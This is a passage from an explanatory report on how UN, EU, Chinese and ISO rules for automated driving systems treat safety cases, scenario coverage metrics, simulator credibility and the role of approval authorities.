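| China's GB 44721-2026 | Issued August 2026 | Mandatory from 1 July 2027 |
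| ISO 34505 and ISO/PAS 34506 | Published June 2025 and October 2026 | Voluntary |

Twelve parties, including China, the EU and the United States, voted for GTR 26, and three abstained, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *ADS* (2026). In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. That was wrong for R185, because the United Nations (2026) gave members of the 1958 agreement six months to object in a notice of 30 July. R185 becomes law unless more than a fifth of them do.

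The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy GTR 26 into its regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*). NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The guidance's proposed chapters include safety cases and advanced testing methods.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Both UN texts require a safety case, a set of claims each supported by arguments and evidence. For the right turn used earlier, the claim might be that the car yields to pedestrians on every crossing in its operational design domain. The evidence might be 10,000 simulated turns, 60 track runs and several thousand miles on city streets, and the argument is the reasoning for why these together support the claim. The manufacturer must show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as "a competent and careful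 human driver".

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, from a company that sells tools for measuring test coverage, quotes the provisions that matter most for scenarios:

- **Generating scenarios.** The manufacturer describes its method and shows that it covers "the appropriate nominal, critical, and failure situations". In a critical situation the ADS must act promptly to avoid or soften a crash. In a failure situation a fault, such as a dead sensor, keeps it from driving. The method has to draw on data, expert knowledge and random generation.
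- **Selecting scenarios.** The manufacturer explains how it chose the cases it ran, including those in which the ADS has to start a fallback, and how it searched the parameter ranges.
- **Measuring coverage.** The safety case states the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". ODD stands for operational design domain.
- **Combining tests.** The assessor judges the coverage of virtual, track and road tests together, so a track test can fill a gap in the simulations.

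Road testing is one of the three kinds of test R185 requires, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that miles driven do not count as evidence. But miles would not be enough without an account of what they covered.

Measured coverage depends heavily on the choice of metric. The right turn has four parameters with ten values each, which gives 10,000 concrete scenarios. The table shows how much of the right turn a well-chosen set of tests can cover by three metrics.

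| Tests | Single values | Pairs of values | Full combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A manufacturer with ten tests can truthfully report full coverage of every parameter. If the car fails only when the pedestrian is fast and the turning radius is tight, those ten tests have a one in ten chance of including that combination. The assessor therefore has to check what the coverage metric measures before considering the reported percentage.

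### The credibility assessment

A simulated test counts as safety evidence only if the manufacturer has shown that the simulator is credible. The UN provisions overlap with an older European list in Annex III, Part 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sorts the evidence into management, description, verification and validation. The items below follow the European list, with unofficial examples for the right turn.

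| Item | Example of evidence |
|---|---|
| *Management:* software releases | A log that links each result to a simulator version |
| Staff experience | Training records of the engineers who built the pedestrian model |
| Origin of input data | A list of the junction recordings used for calibration, with their tracking errors |
| Traceable output | Stored settings and random seeds, so that an assessor can rerun any case |
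| *Description:* assumptions and limits | A statement that simulated rain affects the tyres but not the lidar |
| Scope | Dry daylight turns at up to 20 km/h |
| Criticality | An analysis of who could be hurt if the simulator wrongly reports a pass |
| *Verification:* code | A check that a car braking at 5 m/s² from 10 m/s stops after 10 metres |
| Numerical error | Halving the time step moves the closest distance by less than a centimetre |
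| Sensitivity | A ranking of the parameters by their effect on the closest distance |
| *Validation:* match with reality | Simulated and measured distances for the same track runs, against a limit fixed beforehand |
| Uncertainty | An interval for the remaining error instead of a single average |

Only the validation items compare the simulator with real traffic or real tests. A simulator whose pedestrians never hesitate could have perfect records for every other item. Under the 2022 text, the manufacturer defines how close the match must be.

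The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on this assessment. European and Japanese authorities are probably also familiar with the approach from driver assistance, because an annex to United Nations Regulation No. 171 sets out similar principles for systems that a driver supervises.

The UN texts changed until shortly before the vote. On 10 June, a proposed amendment listed by UNECE added a duty to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The guidance on applying the texts is still a draft. Its November 2026 version covers evidence, test environments and the structure of the safety case, and WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027 (UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)). Until it is adopted, a manufacturer preparing for R185 can't be sure which evidence an assessor will accept for each item.

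### Who judges the evidence

Under R185 the judge is a national approval authority or its technical service, a testing organisation that the authority appoints. Under GTR 26, each country decides who assesses. The assessor has four tasks:

1. Audit the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks over the vehicle's life.
2. Assess the test environments, including the simulator.
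3. Assess the safety case and the tests behind it.
4. Run or request confirmatory tests. GTR 26 leaves this to each country's choice.

The fourth task could be the strongest check on a simulator, but its value depends on where the tests take place. In April the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) proposed guidance that would allow confirmatory tests to be virtual, within the scope of the toolchain. If the assessor reruns ten cases in the manufacturer's own simulator and gets the same results, the manufacturer has reported honestly. The rerun would not reveal an error in the simulator, such as simulated drivers who brake a second too early, because the error affects both sets of results. Track tests would reveal it if the assessor picks cases in which another driver has to react.

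The standards body SAE International wanted the guidance to let assessors name missing scenarios and ask for more evidence. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), assessors could also vary the tested conditions to check that the manufacturer's evidence is representative. This would make it harder for manufacturers to submit only the cases that went well.

Under mutual recognition, if one country approves a car under R185, the other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. In January, Switzerland asked whether an authority that only receives an approval also needs the required competencies, and the British representative answered that only the authority granting it does (UNECE). If one authority accepts a weak simulation, the car could therefore be allowed on the roads of many countries.

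The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told NHTSA that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft foresaw. Its members would benefit from a lighter review, but a British paper on the UN texts also found some requirements with no matching assessment provision and some assessment provisions with no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs). The UN working group has a three-year extension to its mandate, and its list of further work includes the testing and credibility provisions.

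### The European and Chinese rules

The European regulation relies less on the manufacturer's own choice of scenarios. It lists situations to test, including a car cutting in, a stationary obstacle that appears when the car ahead changes lane, and parking. The 2022 text also suggests a target for the whole system of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although a manufacturer may justify another measure. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, compared with one per 92 million in Kalra and Paddock's American benchmark. The target applies to the automated vehicle and doesn't limit the simulator's error. A March 2026 amendment changed parts of Annex III and added specifications for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

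China's representative said in January that the country's national regulation built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions. Earlier Chinese research on traffic rules, summarised in UNECE (2025), shows how detailed such provisions can be. It divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 evaluation criteria and checks them by simulation, on closed sites and on public roads. This method is much closer to a fixed examination than the UN approach is, but it is a research method and not the text of GB 44721-2026.

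### Two ISO standards

ISO 34505 helps a manufacturer decide which scenarios to test. According to ISO (2025), it provides methods to evaluate scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity, check coverage of the requirements and the operational domain, and prioritise test cases. Under the standard, a scenario then becomes a test case with an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a platform and an expected result. For the right turn, the platform might be a simulator and the expected result a distance of at least 2.5 metres from the pedestrian.

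ISO/PAS 34506 deals with the simulator. It sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment, both in closed loop and in open loop, where the ADS receives fixed inputs and its decisions do not change the scene. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification:

- **Performance** of the environment, for example how closely its results match track tests.
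- **Development process**, for example how its makers test and release changes.
- **Usage**, for example whether the engineers run it only for the conditions it suits.

ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard and with less consensus. A PAS can support the evidence for R185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

ISO (2026) does not apply to the validation of individual simulation models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or to the performance of the ADS. Qualifying an environment therefore doesn't show that the car is safe or that a new pedestrian model loaded into the environment is sound. The manufacturer has to establish both separately.

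### What the rules mean for synthetic scenarios

Under R185, manufacturers must now use randomly generated synthetic scenarios as well as scenarios from recordings and experts. The provisions that Foretellix quotes set no separate test for synthetic scenarios. They must pass the same checks for coverage, consistency and relevance as other scenarios, and the simulator that produced or ran them must be credible.

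The coverage provisions do not require scenarios to occur in their natural proportions, so a set of scenarios can meet them without being representative. A careful assessor would still ask for exposure data if the safety case includes a crash rate. ISO 34505 comes closer by including frequency among its criteria, but it is voluntary.

The UN texts do not set a numerical tolerance for the difference between simulated and real traffic either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that they contain no benchmark for "sufficient" validation and no guidance on how many scenarios are enough. The manufacturer and the assessor have to settle both questions.

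Whether a manufacturer must address future mixed traffic depends largely on whether that traffic is "reasonably foreseeable". No street today has 40% automated cars, but a car approved in 2027 may well drive on one during its working life. Either the manufacturer or the assessor could argue that such a street is reasonably foreseeable, or that it is not.

Monitoring after approval partly solves this problem, because manufacturers must report safety-relevant events and can compare them with the simulator's predictions. The European Commission has tested warning measures for this purpose on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the American SHRP2 recordings. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (GlobalAutoRegs). Near misses are common enough to test a simulator within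 months, long before there are enough deaths to compare.

### Should regulators set the numbers?

One reason to leave the limits open is that simulations have many uses, and a single legal tolerance would be too strict for lane keeping or too loose for a left turn with a one-second gap. Methods also change quickly, so a tolerance set in 2026 might suit rule-based traffic models but not the learned models that are replacing them. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members license drivers and register vehicles, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA (2026)).

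The carmakers object that the credibility rules are too prescriptive, down to the qualifications of individual staff, but too vague about when testing is complete. These complaints are consistent, because a manufacturer can produce staff records without knowing whether its simulator will pass.

Opponents reply that a company should not set its own safety test. The European Transport Safety Council argued in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show that they meet them. Sifakis similarly objects that the American practice of publishing mileage leaves no clear rule for how a company proves safety. He told 肖 that China's compliance tests may slow the technology down but will be an advantage in the long run.

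The objection is strongest when the manufacturer can pick the limit after seeing the result. An authority could guard against that without writing a numerical limit into law by requiring the advance protocol that Wu recommends. R185 already requires the safety case to include verification and validation plans with metrics and targets. The guidance could specify by March whether those plans must be fixed before the tests.
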